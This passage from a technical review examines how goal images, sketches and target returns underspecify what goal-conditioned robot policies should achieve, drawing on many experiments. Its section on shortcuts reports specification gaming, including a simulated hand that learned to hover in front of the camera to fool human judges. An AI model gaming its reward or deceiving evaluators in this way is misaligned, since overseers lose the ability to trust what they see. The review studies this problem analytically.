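There are two plausible explanations for what the goal-image policy did. It may have acted on the disagreement between the view and the photograph, as the difference rule would (*correction*). Or the crowded scene may have been so unlike its training data that its behaviour deteriorated, as it would with any unfamiliar input (*confusion*). Sundaresan and colleagues use both ideas, attributing the retrying to excessive attention to pixel-level detail and the errors with distractors to the policy being "easily confused by the distribution shift".

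The retrying in tidy scenes supports the correction explanation. The first six rows of the table had no distractors, yet the goal-image policy retried excessively in about 20 of 90 runs, against 5 for the sketch policy and 1 for the instruction policy. It retried most when knocking objects over, where a can rarely lands exactly as the photograph shows, and least when opening and closing drawers, where a simple movement can reproduce the final scene almost exactly. The sketch policy occasionally made the same mistake. In one run it kept shifting a bag of chips that was already well aligned, and ended up turning it the wrong way. These runs show that the goal-image policy tries to correct small differences in the position of the right object, but they don't show that it would also try to remove a distractor.

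The objects the robot picked up in the cluttered scenes suggest that it confused similar-looking items. The goal-image policy often cycled between lifting and putting down the wrong object. In one published example, it took a blue can of Pepsi instead of a blue bag of chips. In another, it dropped a green can too early and went for a green bag. If it had been correcting differences between the scene and the goal photograph, any object missing from the photograph would have served equally well, and there would be no reason for the wrong object to share the right one's colour. However, a few published examples are not enough to establish a pattern.

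Policies that receive no goal image can also fail among distractors. *What Matters, When?* (2026) tested ACT, a widely used imitation policy, and the standard version failed every trial with mixed distractors on the table. These failures cannot have come from trying to correct differences between the scene and a goal image. Varying the appearance of the training images alone restored success to 100% on one task and 64% on another. This strengthens the worry about the varied goals in the sketch policy's training, although the variety there was of a different kind.

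A policy can also reach for the wrong object without mistaking it for the target. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that current robot foundation models, which are large policies trained on data from many tasks, were harmed relatively little by distractors of the same category, colour or shape as the target, and much more by another object in the target's usual place. The models often reached for the remembered position regardless of what was there.

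The sketch policy faced the same cluttered tables, but it retried in only two runs, up from one. If confusion from an unfamiliar view were enough to cause the failures, both policies' performance should have suffered. So the goal image probably contributed, unless the sketch policy's more varied training had made it more robust in general.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying whether the distractors appear in the live scene, the goal image, or both. Sundaresan and colleagues put them only in the live scene.

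| Distractors in the live scene | Distractors in the goal image | Expected under correction | Expected under confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | normal success | normal success |
| yes | no | failures | failures |
| yes | yes | near-normal success | failures |
| no | yes | failures | near-normal success |

The distractors should be objects that are common in the training data, because otherwise the goal image in the last row would be unfamiliar. Both policies should train on equally varied goals. It would also help to replace the goal image with the current camera frame once the robot has put the object in an acceptable place, which would remove every difference between the two images. A robot that was correcting differences should then stop retrying, while a confused one probably wouldn't.

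### Changed light, background and clutter

The experiments by Fang and colleagues closely resemble the case in the third row of that table, because their goal images are edited copies of the current view. If the room is dark, the goal image should be dark too. They compared a policy with and without goal images on two tasks with a real robot arm, in normal and dim light.

| | Task 1, normal | Task 1, dim | Task 2, normal | Task 2, dim |
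|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without goal image | 56.7% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| With goal image | 71.7% | 51.7% | 43.3% | 36.7% |

Dim light reduced success even for the policy without a goal image, which is a clear case of confusion. Adding a goal image with the same dim light didn't make the drop worse and may have reduced it. With 30 trials per setting, chance could explain any one of the differences, but they all favor the goal image.

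The same method gave similar results in a simulator that varies the background, lighting, textures and distractors. Goal images raised the average success of all three policies in the changed scenes. For the best policy, CogACT, changing the scene cut success from 74.5% to 61.3% without goal images and from 80.5% to 74.7% with them. Goal images didn't protect the other two policies from scene changes in the same way. Irrelevant detail in the images did no visible harm when it agreed with the scene, as expected from the training mechanism.

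Some details change during the task without anyone wanting them to. A push that moves one block can easily nudge its neighbours, and the last frame records the nudge as clearly as the intended move. Hindsight relabelling makes both part of the goal. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to push objects to a given place, push them together or push one away from the others. The operator names the type of push and marks two points on the camera image. These points contain none of the accidental changes that a goal image records. On every task they tested, this policy did better than policies with goal images, or about as well.

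Goal images can work in poor light under easy conditions. *GR-VIP* (2026) uses a goal image to guide a robot to a docking station, and the robot docked in all 10 low-light trials. It started each of these trials 30 or 80 centimetres from the station, facing it directly.

### Goal images from image generators

Editing the current view removes the disagreement only if the editor leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Fang and colleagues' image editor often changed the brightness or lost secondary objects when it ran without the step that ties the new image to the old one. Chatterjee and colleagues kept the policies frozen in their October 2026 comparison of image generators, so only the source of the goal images changed.

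Their own generator, SGE-Goal, first uses ready-made detection models to mark the region of the current view that contains the objects to be moved. A fine-tuned image model then predicts the region where these objects will end up. A second fine-tuned model draws the goal image from the view, the instruction and the two regions, and its training loss penalises changes anywhere else. The researchers applied this method to two openly available image editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 klein.

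The tests on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, included single tasks and chains of up to five. In a chain, each generated goal image becomes the starting picture for the next one, so an unwanted change carries over. The table shows the success of GR-MG, a policy that receives the instruction as well as the goal image.

| Source of the goal image | One task | Five tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Real picture of the finished scene | 73.6% | not tested |
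| SGE-Goal with FLUX.1 Kontext | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| SGE-Goal with FLUX.2 klein | 71.8% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without SGE-Goal | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| No image, instruction only | 59.0% | 0.2% |

A poor goal image can be worse than none. On single tasks, GR-MG scored almost nine points lower with the instruction and pictures from the unmodified FLUX.1 Kontext than with the instruction alone. In longer chains of tasks, even these pictures helped a little.

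The usual measures of image quality rank the models differently. On CALVIN images, GPT Image 1.5 scored highest on I2I-Bench, a general benchmark for image editing, and Gemini 3 Pro Image came second. Gemini scored highest on the researchers' own 15-property measure. Yet both versions of SGE-Goal gave better control targets than either model, both with GR-MG and with a second policy, GHIL-Glue. Unlike the commercial editors, SGE-Goal was trained on CALVIN images. But a version of FLUX.1 Kontext with the same fine-tuning and no marked regions reached only 50.7%, so familiarity with the benchmark explains little of the lead in that case.

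The reversal is not general, however. On SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator that closely predicts success on real robots, Gemini 3 Pro Image led with 12 successes in 96 episodes (12.5%), followed by the SGE-Goal versions with 10 (10.4%) and 8 (8.3%). These results are too close to rank with any confidence. GPT Image 1.5 succeeded twice, despite having the highest I2I-Bench score on the corresponding images. Even on CALVIN, image quality and success had a rank correlation of about 0.67 across all nine generators. Image-quality rankings therefore help identify weak editors but do not reliably identify the best one.

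The study gives only patchy support to the idea that unrequested changes mislead a policy. Across three policies on CALVIN and one on SIMPLER-Bridge, rank correlations with success had magnitudes of 0.59 to 0.87 for unrelated colour changes, 0.47 to 0.73 for unrelated cropping, and only 0.05 to 0.29 for objects that the generator had invented. If unrequested changes did harm only because the robot tries to reproduce them, invented objects should have been among the most harmful errors, because the robot can never make the scene match them. The weaker correlations are not very reliable, because there were at most nine generators to compare.

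The harm from a bad goal image also depends on what else the policy receives. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the third CALVIN policy themselves. When it received only goal images, its success rate on single tasks varied by 20 percentage points depending on the image generator. When it also received the instruction, the rate varied by 4 points. Fang and colleagues found no such protection. On one set of simulated tasks, their base policy succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with the instruction alone, 89.5% with a good goal image added and 50.4% with a degraded one. The difference may come from how the policies were trained. Chatterjee and colleagues gave their policy either the image or the instruction in each training example, so it learned to work from the instruction alone. Fang and colleagues trained theirs with both together.

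### When the detail costs little, and when the task needs it

Unneeded detail is sometimes harmless. Cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it, is a simple example that involves no camera. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, chose $[0, 0, 0, 0]$ as the goal state. This specifies an upright pole and also a stationary cart in the middle of the track. The reward depends only on the pole, so balancing it half a metre to the left would be just as good.

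The researchers gave a reinforcement learner extra reward for getting closer to this goal, measuring closeness by an estimate of how many actions away the goal was. In cart-pole, the extra reward neither helped nor harmed. In another test, a car must reach the top of a hill, so the goal state describes the actual task. There, the extra reward made learning faster and the final result better.

Specifying the cart's position did no harm, though, because the extra reward was potential shaping, the kind of change described earlier that leaves the best behaviour the same. The original reward still counts, so a learner can eventually ignore the cart's position. An outcome-conditioned policy has no second source of information about what matters. Steccanella and Jonsson also tested a planner that steered directly towards $[0, 0, 0, 0]$, and its total reward was similar. Centring the cart is easy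 and compatible with keeping the pole upright. The extra demand would matter more if the cart started near the end of the track and moving it to the middle risked dropping the pole.

In other tasks, the exact position matters. A robot that stops five centimetres from its charging station may not charge, whereas a mug can be that far from its place in the photograph and still be on the shelf. In a further test of *GR-VIP*, a goal image showed the desired position relative to each of four targets absent from the training demonstrations. Over 12 runs, each starting a metre away, the robot stopped within millimetres of the requested position. To match this precision, an instruction would have to list distances and angles, which the operator would first have to measure.

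The results of Sundaresan and colleagues also support this. In tidy scenes, the goal-image policy placed objects more accurately than the instruction policy in four of the six tasks. The exceptions were opening and closing a drawer, where a short instruction can specify everything that matters. Among the kinds of drawing, the most detailed, edge maps computed from the photograph, gave the smallest errors. With rougher sketches the robot sometimes turned an object the wrong way, and with one freehand sketch it went for the wrong drawer. Methods that mark which details matter are designed to keep this precision while leaving out the irrelevant details.

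## Different outcomes that match the same goal image

Suppose the light, the tablecloth and the bowl in the operator's photograph all agree with the scene in front of the robot, so that no irrelevant detail can mislead it. The photograph can still match attempts that the operator would reject. Write $s_T$ for the complete physical state at the end of an attempt and $c$ for the camera, which turns a state into an image. An attempt matches the goal image $g$ when

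$$c(s_T) = g.$$

Many physical states satisfy this equation, because a camera records only the light that reaches its lens at one moment. The equation also leaves out the states before $s_T$.

### What a final frame cannot show

The mug in mid-air resembles the goal image because the camera image doesn't record depth. Suppose the shelf is one metre from the camera and a mug standing on it appears 40 pixels tall. If the gripper holds the mug five centimetres in front of the shelf, the mug is 95 cm from the camera and appears $40/0.95 \approx 42$ pixels tall. It looks only about two pixels taller than it would on the shelf, but it will fall when the gripper opens.

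Other facts leave no trace in the frame at all.

| Hidden fact | Two outcomes with the same final frame | What would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a closed container | milk in the fridge, or in the cupboard beside it | opening the doors |
| Objects outside the frame | spoon in its drawer, or on the floor | another camera |
| Weight | kettle full, or empty | lifting the kettle |
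| Temperature | soup hot, or cold | a thermometer |
| Fastening | lid screwed tight, or resting on the jar | turning the lid |
| Whether the state will last | mug at rest, or starting to slide off | waiting a few seconds |
| What happened on the way | vase off camera intact, or broken | a wider view of the whole attempt |

Batra and colleagues, who warn about hidden objects and containers, suggest replacing the single image with a series of images of the finished scene. Someone would choose camera positions that resolve what a single image leaves ambiguous, for example by including a view inside the fridge. They call this a video goal, but it shows only the finished scene, not how the robot got there. They also propose letting the robot explore the finished scene before someone disturbs it. If the robot can touch things while exploring, it could lift the kettle and try the lid.

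A more exact description of the scene doesn't necessarily specify weight or stability. Batra and colleagues describe a state by the position and orientation of every rigid part, which they note appears to leave out velocity, mass and friction. Perfect coordinates for every object would still fit both the full kettle and the empty one, as well as a mug sliding through its goal position.

Batra and colleagues propose a separate "do no harm" test for damage the robot causes while carrying out the task. A robot that fails it scores zero, however well it has arranged the objects. The simplest version checks that nothing outside the task has moved. In a simulator, the test can also check the greatest force or acceleration that each object underwent, which would detect a mug slammed down in the right place. Evaluators use the test to score the robot, but a policy that receives only a goal image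 has no access to it.

How much harm a hidden fact does depends on the recordings, as with the mug in mid-air. If the operator wants the milk in the fridge, a perfectly fitted policy puts it in the cupboard only as often as it ends up there in the recordings that match the goal image.

### Three routes to a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a behaviour that matches the target without producing the outcome the operator meant the target to represent. Let $d$ be the difference between the final view and the goal image, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference that still counts as a match. A robot can take a shortcut by reaching a *lookalike state*, such as the one with the milk in the cupboard, where $d is practically zero but the outcome is unacceptable. It can also make an *early stop*, in a state that visibly differs from the goal image but by less than $\varepsilon$. Or it can *alter the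 view* to match the goal image, for instance by knocking the camera or holding something in front of it.

These routes need different precautions. A smaller $\varepsilon$ prevents early stops but doesn't rule out lookalikes. A second camera separates many lookalikes and makes it harder to alter the view, because one obstruction would have to produce the right picture from two directions. Neither precaution helps when the difference is invisible to a camera, as when the soup is cold.

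Goal images also prevent some shortcuts that a written reward allows. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of systems that satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, the designers wanted a red block stacked on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller written objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A photograph of the finished stack shows both conditions, even if the designers never thought to specify them.

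### Stopping at a near match

A small object contributes very little to the difference between two images. An object of 20 by 20 pixels fills 400 of the 90,000 pixels in a 300 by 300 image, or 0.44%. Suppose it differs from the background by 100 brightness levels out of 255. If the object is missing from the final view, the average difference per pixel is

$$\frac{400 \times 100}{90{,}000} \approx 0.44 \text{ levels}.$$

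If the object is in the wrong place, it is missing from one patch of the image and covers another, so the difference doubles to 0.89. Brightening the whole room by one level, which nobody would notice, produces a larger difference of 1. The robot's arm is usually far larger than the object. If the arm covers 9,000 pixels at the same contrast, moving it into the photographed pose reduces the difference over 20 times as much as putting the object in its place.

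Most policies, however, learn from the recordings how to tell when an attempt is over, rather than comparing pixels. Those of Sundaresan and colleagues had an explicit command for ending the episode. In one task, the robot had to stand a can or bottle upright in 15 different scenes. The policies given a goal image or a sketch tended to put the object in the right place and then end the episode without standing it up. The policy given a written instruction did stand it up, but it had the largest position error, at 7.84 pixels, compared with 5.08 for the sketch policy and 4.18 for the goal-image policy.

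The position error compares the centres of the objects, so a can lying on its side in the right place scores well. A success test that accepted any error below 6 pixels would, on average, pass the two policies that left the can lying and fail the one that stood it up. People who rated videos of the attempts noticed the problem and gave the sketch policy low marks on this task. The instruction policy's larger error doesn't mean it failed to follow its instruction, because an instruction to place a can upright doesn't specify a position.

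The choice of success test matters just as much in the standard that Batra and colleagues propose. They list several ways to check whether an object has reached its goal. The simplest, the distance between centres, also ignores orientation. Another divides the volume shared by the achieved and intended placements by the total volume they cover. If a drinks carton 6 cm wide, 6 cm deep and 12 cm tall should stand upright but lies on its side at the same spot, the two placements share a 6 cm cube, or 216 cm³, and together cover 648 cm³. The score is one third, so a threshold of one half would reject the placement.

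The reason the policies stopped is less clear. In their main text, Sundaresan and colleagues describe the two policies as ending the episode without detecting that the can needed turning, which would be an early stop. In the appendix they write that the policies "struggle" to turn it, which would be an ordinary lack of skill. The recordings must contain the movement, since the instruction policy learned it from the same data, but the other two policies may never have learned to connect it with a picture of a standing can. The sketch policy sometimes performed the wrong trained skill in other tasks too. The goal-image policy retried excessively in 4 of the 15 upright runs, so it didn't always stop at the first near match.

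The result may therefore show a policy trained only on recordings taking a shortcut, but it doesn't clearly demonstrate one. A cleaner test would start with the can lying exactly where the goal image shows it standing. If the policy ended the episode immediately, it would have treated the scene as finished, whereas if it tried to turn the can upright and failed, it would lack the skill.

### Changing what the camera sees

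Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping the object. The case comes from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences.

The hand learned from human comparisons rather than a goal image. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand seemed to be doing better. A reward model, a network that estimates how good a behaviour is, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the hand to maximise this predicted reward. When people mistook hovering for grasping, training made hovering more frequent.

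The comparison with goal images holds with respect to the view, because in both settings a flat picture represents the object's state, and a hand in the line of sight can produce the right picture without the right state. The mug photograph shows the gripper just as it lets go, so the gripper hides part of the mug and part of the shelf behind it. An empty gripper in the same pose would hide the same part of the shelf, and the image would differ from the goal only in lacking the visible part of the mug.

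The two cases differ in how the behaviour arose. The simulated hand tried many movements, and its training reinforced whichever ones convinced people. A policy trained on recordings doesn't try movements during training, so people can't reinforce its errors by mistakenly approving them. If no recorded arm ever finished by blocking the camera, the policy is unlikely to start doing so. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that further human feedback can correct a reward model that an agent exploits, and a policy that learns only from a fixed set of recordings gets no such correction.

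### Copying a shortcut or searching for one

An outcome-conditioned policy learns by imitation, so it can pick up shortcuts only from its recordings, such as the 20 in which the mug ended in mid-air, or through faulty generalisation. If the policies of Sundaresan and colleagues did mistake a can on its side for an upright one, the cause was faulty generalisation. Each training goal came from the last frame of its own recording, so a recording with an upright can as its goal could not have ended with that can on its side.

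A planner needs neither source. It predicts what various movements would lead to and picks the one whose predicted view comes closest to the goal image. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a planner of this kind, called V-JEPA 2-AC. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change when the robot acts. The world model doesn't predict pixels. Another network, the encoder, turns each camera frame into a grid of numbers called features, and the world model predicts the features of later frames. Let $z_t$ be the features of the current frame, $z_g$ those of the goal image, and $q_t$ the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. The planner looks for the actions $a_{1:H}$ that minimise

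$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:H}) = \lVert P(a_{1:H};\, q_t, z_t) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $P$ is the world model's prediction after $H$ steps and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. In the robot experiments, $H$ was 1 and each decision went as follows:

1. The program draws 800 candidate movements at random.
2. The world model predicts the features that would follow each one.
3. The program keeps the ten movements whose predictions come closest to the goal features, and draws new candidates around them.
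4. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the resulting movement, the camera takes a new frame, and the search starts again.

Each decision took 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

The world model learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The video had no labels for the task or for success. The planner uses these recordings only to learn what movements do, so how often people chose a movement does not directly affect which movement it chooses.

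Given the mug photograph, an ideal imitator leaves the mug in mid-air as often as it ends there in the matching recordings, whereas a planner ignores how common each ending was. The predicted view is very close to the photograph whether the mug is on the shelf or in mid-air, so the planner's choice depends on small differences in the features and on the path of the search. The mug passes through the space in front of the shelf on its way, and a planner that looks only one step ahead might stop there once no further movement seems to improve the match. A planner could also reach an ending that resembles the photograph but appears in none of the recordings.

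Searching through hundreds of candidate movements adds another risk, because the best score may go to a movement whose result the world model wrongly predicts will resemble the goal. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were unlike most of the training data. The new frame after each movement also corrects the prediction before the error can grow. A better world model would reduce this risk, but it would not help when different outcomes look the same. Putting the milk in the cupboard and putting it in the fridge lead to the same final frame, so even a perfect prediction would be the same for both.

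### How well planning towards a goal image works

Assran and colleagues compared their planner with an imitator. They made the imitator by further training Octo, an existing robot policy, on the full dataset that the planner's video came from. During this training, the goal images came from up to 20 steps later in the same recording. Both systems controlled robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. The table gives average success rates over ten trials per task in each laboratory.

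| Task | Octo (imitator) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner did at least as well on every task. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two systems also had different networks and different earlier training. Success rates don't show how failed attempts ended, so we can't tell from the table whether either system ever stopped at a near match.

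For pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave the planner two images in addition to the final one, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10, and the final one for 4. Without the extra images, a planner that looks one step ahead may leave the object behind. Moving the empty gripper straight to its final position makes most of the view match the goal image, whereas fetching a small object may make the match worse for a while.

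In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) planned without the intermediate images. Their planner, released that October, belongs to the same family but has a much larger world model and plans several steps ahead. On a real arm with a single goal image, the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, grasped the object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it in 27%. For a version half that size, the rates were 60%, 30% and 21%.

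One of their simulated tasks resembles the small-object calculation. The robot had to push an object towards a target position and then return to its starting pose. The arm looked the same in the first view and in the goal image, so a robot that never moved would match everything except the object. No world model succeeded until its training had used around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, even though the test required only that the object move towards its target. Moving the gripper to a requested pose began to work at about $10^{20}$. Zholus and colleagues attribute the delay to how much a model must learn about how objects behave. The object's small share of the view may also contribute, although distances between features need not follow distances between pixels.

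The same work gives some evidence that imitators depend more heavily on what people chose to record. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that imitates recordings and follows written instructions. It picked up and placed the object in 53% of attempts, about twice the planner's rate, but never lifted it on request. They suspect that the verb "lift" is too rare in the recordings, which are mostly of picking and placing. They also caution that the two systems are not directly comparable, since they differ in training and in the kind of target they receive.

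### What the features leave out

Comparing features instead of pixels creates a second place where different outcomes can become indistinguishable. If $f$ is the encoder, the planner is trying to achieve

$$f(c(s_T)) = f(g),$$

and two scenes that look different to a person may still have nearly the same features. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that learning to predict features doesn't by itself encourage the features to retain what a robot needs for control. They therefore added two further training objectives. One makes consecutive features informative about the action between them, and the other ties them to the physical configuration and its motion. Adding the tie to physical configuration improved planning on all four of their benchmark tasks, compared with the action objective alone.

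Feature distance can also be a poor guide when the robot is far from its goal. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found this guidance so weak at large distances that some competing planners, those that compared images patch by patch, were also given the true target position until the gripper was within 30 cm of it. The paper's own method, which represents a scene as a set of objects, used only the goal images.

V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to the camera's position. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before they settled on one that worked. The robot's base is often outside the frame, so the model has to infer from the image which way "forward" and "left" point for the arm. When the researchers moved the camera around the table, the error in these directions grew almost in proportion to the angle. For real movements of about 5 cm, the model's inferred movements were off by roughly 1.6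 cm. The researchers suggest that a robot could measure the error by making random movements and then rotate its planned actions to compensate, but they didn't do this in their experiments.

In three reaching tests, the arm nevertheless came within 4 cm of its goal, because it could correct its course with each new frame. In the mug task, a 4 cm error along the shelf would do no harm. Toward or away from the camera, the same error would be most of the 5 cm between a mug on the shelf and a mug held in front of it. Zholus and colleagues used a second camera on the wrist of their real arm, and its different angle would make that gap easier to detect.

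## Different behaviours that earn the same return

A target return doesn't depend on camera placement, but it leaves out even more than a goal image does. It reduces a whole trajectory to one number, so every trajectory with that total matches the target.

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels down an office corridor. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every second and 5 for every collision. Let $d$ be 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't, $t$ the time in seconds and $c$ the number of collisions. Then

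$$R = 10d - t - 5c.$$

A careful delivery that takes 7 seconds returns $10 - 7 = 3$. A delivery that takes 2 seconds and knocks into a chair also returns $10 - 2 - 5 = 3$, so an operator who requests a return of 3 hasn't specified which one they want. The table lists the deliveries that match each of three targets, in whole seconds, assuming the fastest possible delivery takes 2 seconds.

| Target return | Runs that match |
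|---|---|
| 8 | delivery in 2 s, no collision |
| 3 | delivery in 7 s, no collision; delivery in 2 s, one collision |
| −2 | delivery in 12 s, no collision; in 7 s, one collision; in 2 s, two collisions; no delivery, stopped after 2 s |

A target of 8 excludes collisions, because a run with a collision returns at most 3. It works this well only because the example involves no chance. Russo notes that when chance is involved, conditioning on very high returns can favour luck over reliable choices. Lower targets match a wider mix of runs, since there are more ways to do the job badly than well. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) likewise describes the low-return behaviour of simulated robots as "highly multimodal", meaning it falls into many distinct kinds.

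An exact target can even lead the robot to hit something. Suppose the operator requests 3, and the robot has driven the first second of the quick route without a collision. The program has subtracted the reward of −1, so the remaining target is 4. Finishing one second later without a collision would earn $-1 + 10 = 9$, which is 5 more than the remaining target. To match the target, the robot must now hit something or stand still for five seconds. A well-fitted policy does whichever the robot did from that point in the matching recordings, so it will hit the chair if the robot did so in all of them.

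*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds an input that changes the request from "a return of $d$" to "a return of more than $d$". In the delivery task, unlike any exact target return, "more than 3" would match every clean delivery that takes less than 7 seconds and no run with a collision. In cart-pole, the policy mostly achieved returns just above the requested threshold.

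### Trade-offs inside the reward and properties missing from it

The reward in this example does count collisions, but it penalises one collision as much as five seconds, so a return of 3 doesn't show whether the robot collided or took five seconds longer. An operator who dislikes this trade-off can request a return of 8 instead. She can also ask the designer to raise the collision penalty to 20, so that the quick run with one collision returns −12 and every target above −12 excludes collisions. Or she can specify time and collisions separately. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) condition policies on several returns at once.

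Now suppose the designer forgot about collisions, so that $R = 10d - t$. The clean 2-second run and the 2-second run that hits the chair both earn a return of 8, so no target return can distinguish between them, however high it is. Changing the points for time and delivery doesn't help either, because both runs take the same time and make the delivery.

The target can still change how often the robot collides, because collisions may be more common at some returns than at others. Suppose 30 of 40 recorded 2-second deliveries include a collision, but only 2 of 40 recorded 7-second deliveries do. A perfectly fitted policy then collides in 75% of runs when the operator requests a return of 8 and in 5% when she requests 3. The highest target, which was the safest when the reward counted collisions, is now the most dangerous.

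Standard benchmarks have both kinds of gap. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and Yang and Zhang describe its reward as forward speed minus a penalty for motor effort. Because the reward trades speed against effort, a fast gait that uses a lot of effort can earn as much as a slower one that uses less. The reward also doesn't include how hard the feet hit the ground, so gaits that differ in this way can earn the same return.

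A target return can still specify a particular behaviour if the two are correlated in the recordings. Yang and Zhang trained their model on ordinary HalfCheetah recordings, then tested it on a different task, running at a speed chosen by the operator. They converted each speed into a target return by linear interpolation, without further training. Their model scored −142.3 on average (closer to zero is better), compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer. A method trained on the speed task itself, with short expert examples as prompts, scored −38.6. The conversion presumably worked because faster runs had higher returns in the recordings. It would fail on data in which many slow, energy-efficient runs earned as much as fast ones.

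In a simulated clinic, asking for more reward also brought more harm. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, trained a policy on simulated treatment records and requested either 40% or 80% of the best recorded return. They compared it with a policy that imitated the records without any target. At the lower target, returns were 22% higher than the imitator's and adverse events were 52% less common. At the higher target, returns were 65% higher but adverse events were only 40% less common. Raising the target therefore increased the return by about a third and adverse events by about a quarter. Both settings were better than imitation, and the researchers present the choice between them as useful control for physicians. But a physician could choose well only if somebody had counted the adverse events separately, because the return alone doesn't show them.

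### What a policy does with a mixed set

Suppose 100 recorded deliveries earn a return of 3. In 70 of them the robot is careful, and in the other 30 it is quick but has a collision. As with the photograph of the mug, a model that represents the full distribution of actions reproduces this mixture, so the robot collides in about 30% of its runs when given a target return of 3. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that even with unlimited data, the ideal policy is still the one given by Bayes' rule. That policy matches the proportions in the recordings, so more recordings in the same proportions wouldn't remove the collisions.

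A network trained on squared error has a different problem, because it outputs a single action. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of the corridor. Half of the recordings steer 30 degrees to the left of it, the other half steer 30 degrees to the right, and all of them return 8. If the network outputs the angle $\hat a$, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12(\hat a - 30)^2 + \tfrac12(\hat a + 30)^2 = \hat a^2 + 900.$$

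The loss is smallest at $\hat a = 0$, which steers the robot straight into the pillar. If the network output 30 degrees, as in one of the good recordings, its loss would be 1,800, twice as high. Every matching recording here is acceptable, so $P(I \mid C) = 1$, but the robot fails every time. If three quarters of the recordings had gone left, the network would steer 15 degrees to the left and perhaps clip the pillar's edge.

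The target return prevents this averaging only when the two routes earn different returns. If passing on the right took a second longer, it would earn 7, and a network that could distinguish 8 from 7 would learn to go left for a target of 8. The Decision Transformer also receives the last few actions, which helps once the robot has begun to turn left, because all the recordings with the same history continue left. But this history doesn't help the robot choose a side in the first place, and if the robot has started straight ahead, its history matches none of the recordings.

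Engineers can avoid averaging by having the network output a probability for each steering angle and then drawing an angle at random according to those probabilities. With equal numbers of left and right turns in the data, "left" and "right" each get a probability of one half and "straight" gets zero, so the robot passes the pillar safely. But random draws also bring back the other problem, because with a target of 3 they reproduce the 30% of runs that collide.

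### Getting the return that was requested

So far, the robot has always achieved the return the operator asked for, but real policies often miss it. The papers on this problem call the match between requested and achieved return "alignment". A policy can be poorly aligned even when only one behaviour earns each return.

Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer's returns nearly matched the requested ones on HalfCheetah and Pong, but later measurements were less favourable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested seven evenly spaced targets per dataset, between the lowest and highest 5% of recorded returns. On a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, the Decision Transformer missed its target by an average of 20 points on Pong, and by between 7 and 37 points on HalfCheetah, depending on the dataset.

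Tanaka and colleagues trace the problem to the network's attention mechanism. At each layer, a transformer updates its features for one item by mixing in features from earlier items, each weighted by an attention score. The scores add up to 1, so more weight on states and actions leaves less for returns. In a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, most of the weight at the item used to predict the next action went to states and little went to returns-to-go. The robot's behaviour fitted this finding. For every target, the return-to-go fell in almost a straight line and ended far below zero, so the robot kept collecting reward at much the same rate after it had reached its target.

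Training doesn't necessarily penalise the network for ignoring the return-to-go. The loss measures only how well the network predicts recorded actions. The last few steps of a slow run already show that the robot is running slowly, so the return-to-go may add little to the prediction.

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer gives the return more influence over the model's actions. Tanaka and colleagues separate the returns-to-go from the states and actions, then use them in two components. One attends only to recent returns-to-go and adds the result to the features of each state and action. The other rescales and shifts those features by amounts that depend on the return-to-go at the same step. Averaged over twelve datasets of simulated robots, the error fell from 19.5 points to 10.8. On Ant, where the recorded returns varied widely, it fell from 23.2 to 3.5. On one HalfCheetah dataset it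 barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3. The new design can't supply information that the recordings lack. The scale may exaggerate the error in such cases, though, because it stretches even a narrow range of recorded returns to 100 points.

Pei and colleagues check each action before the robot takes it. Their method, Doctor, trains a transformer to fill in missing parts of recorded trajectories and also to estimate an action value, which is the return that should follow an action. At each step, the program does the following:

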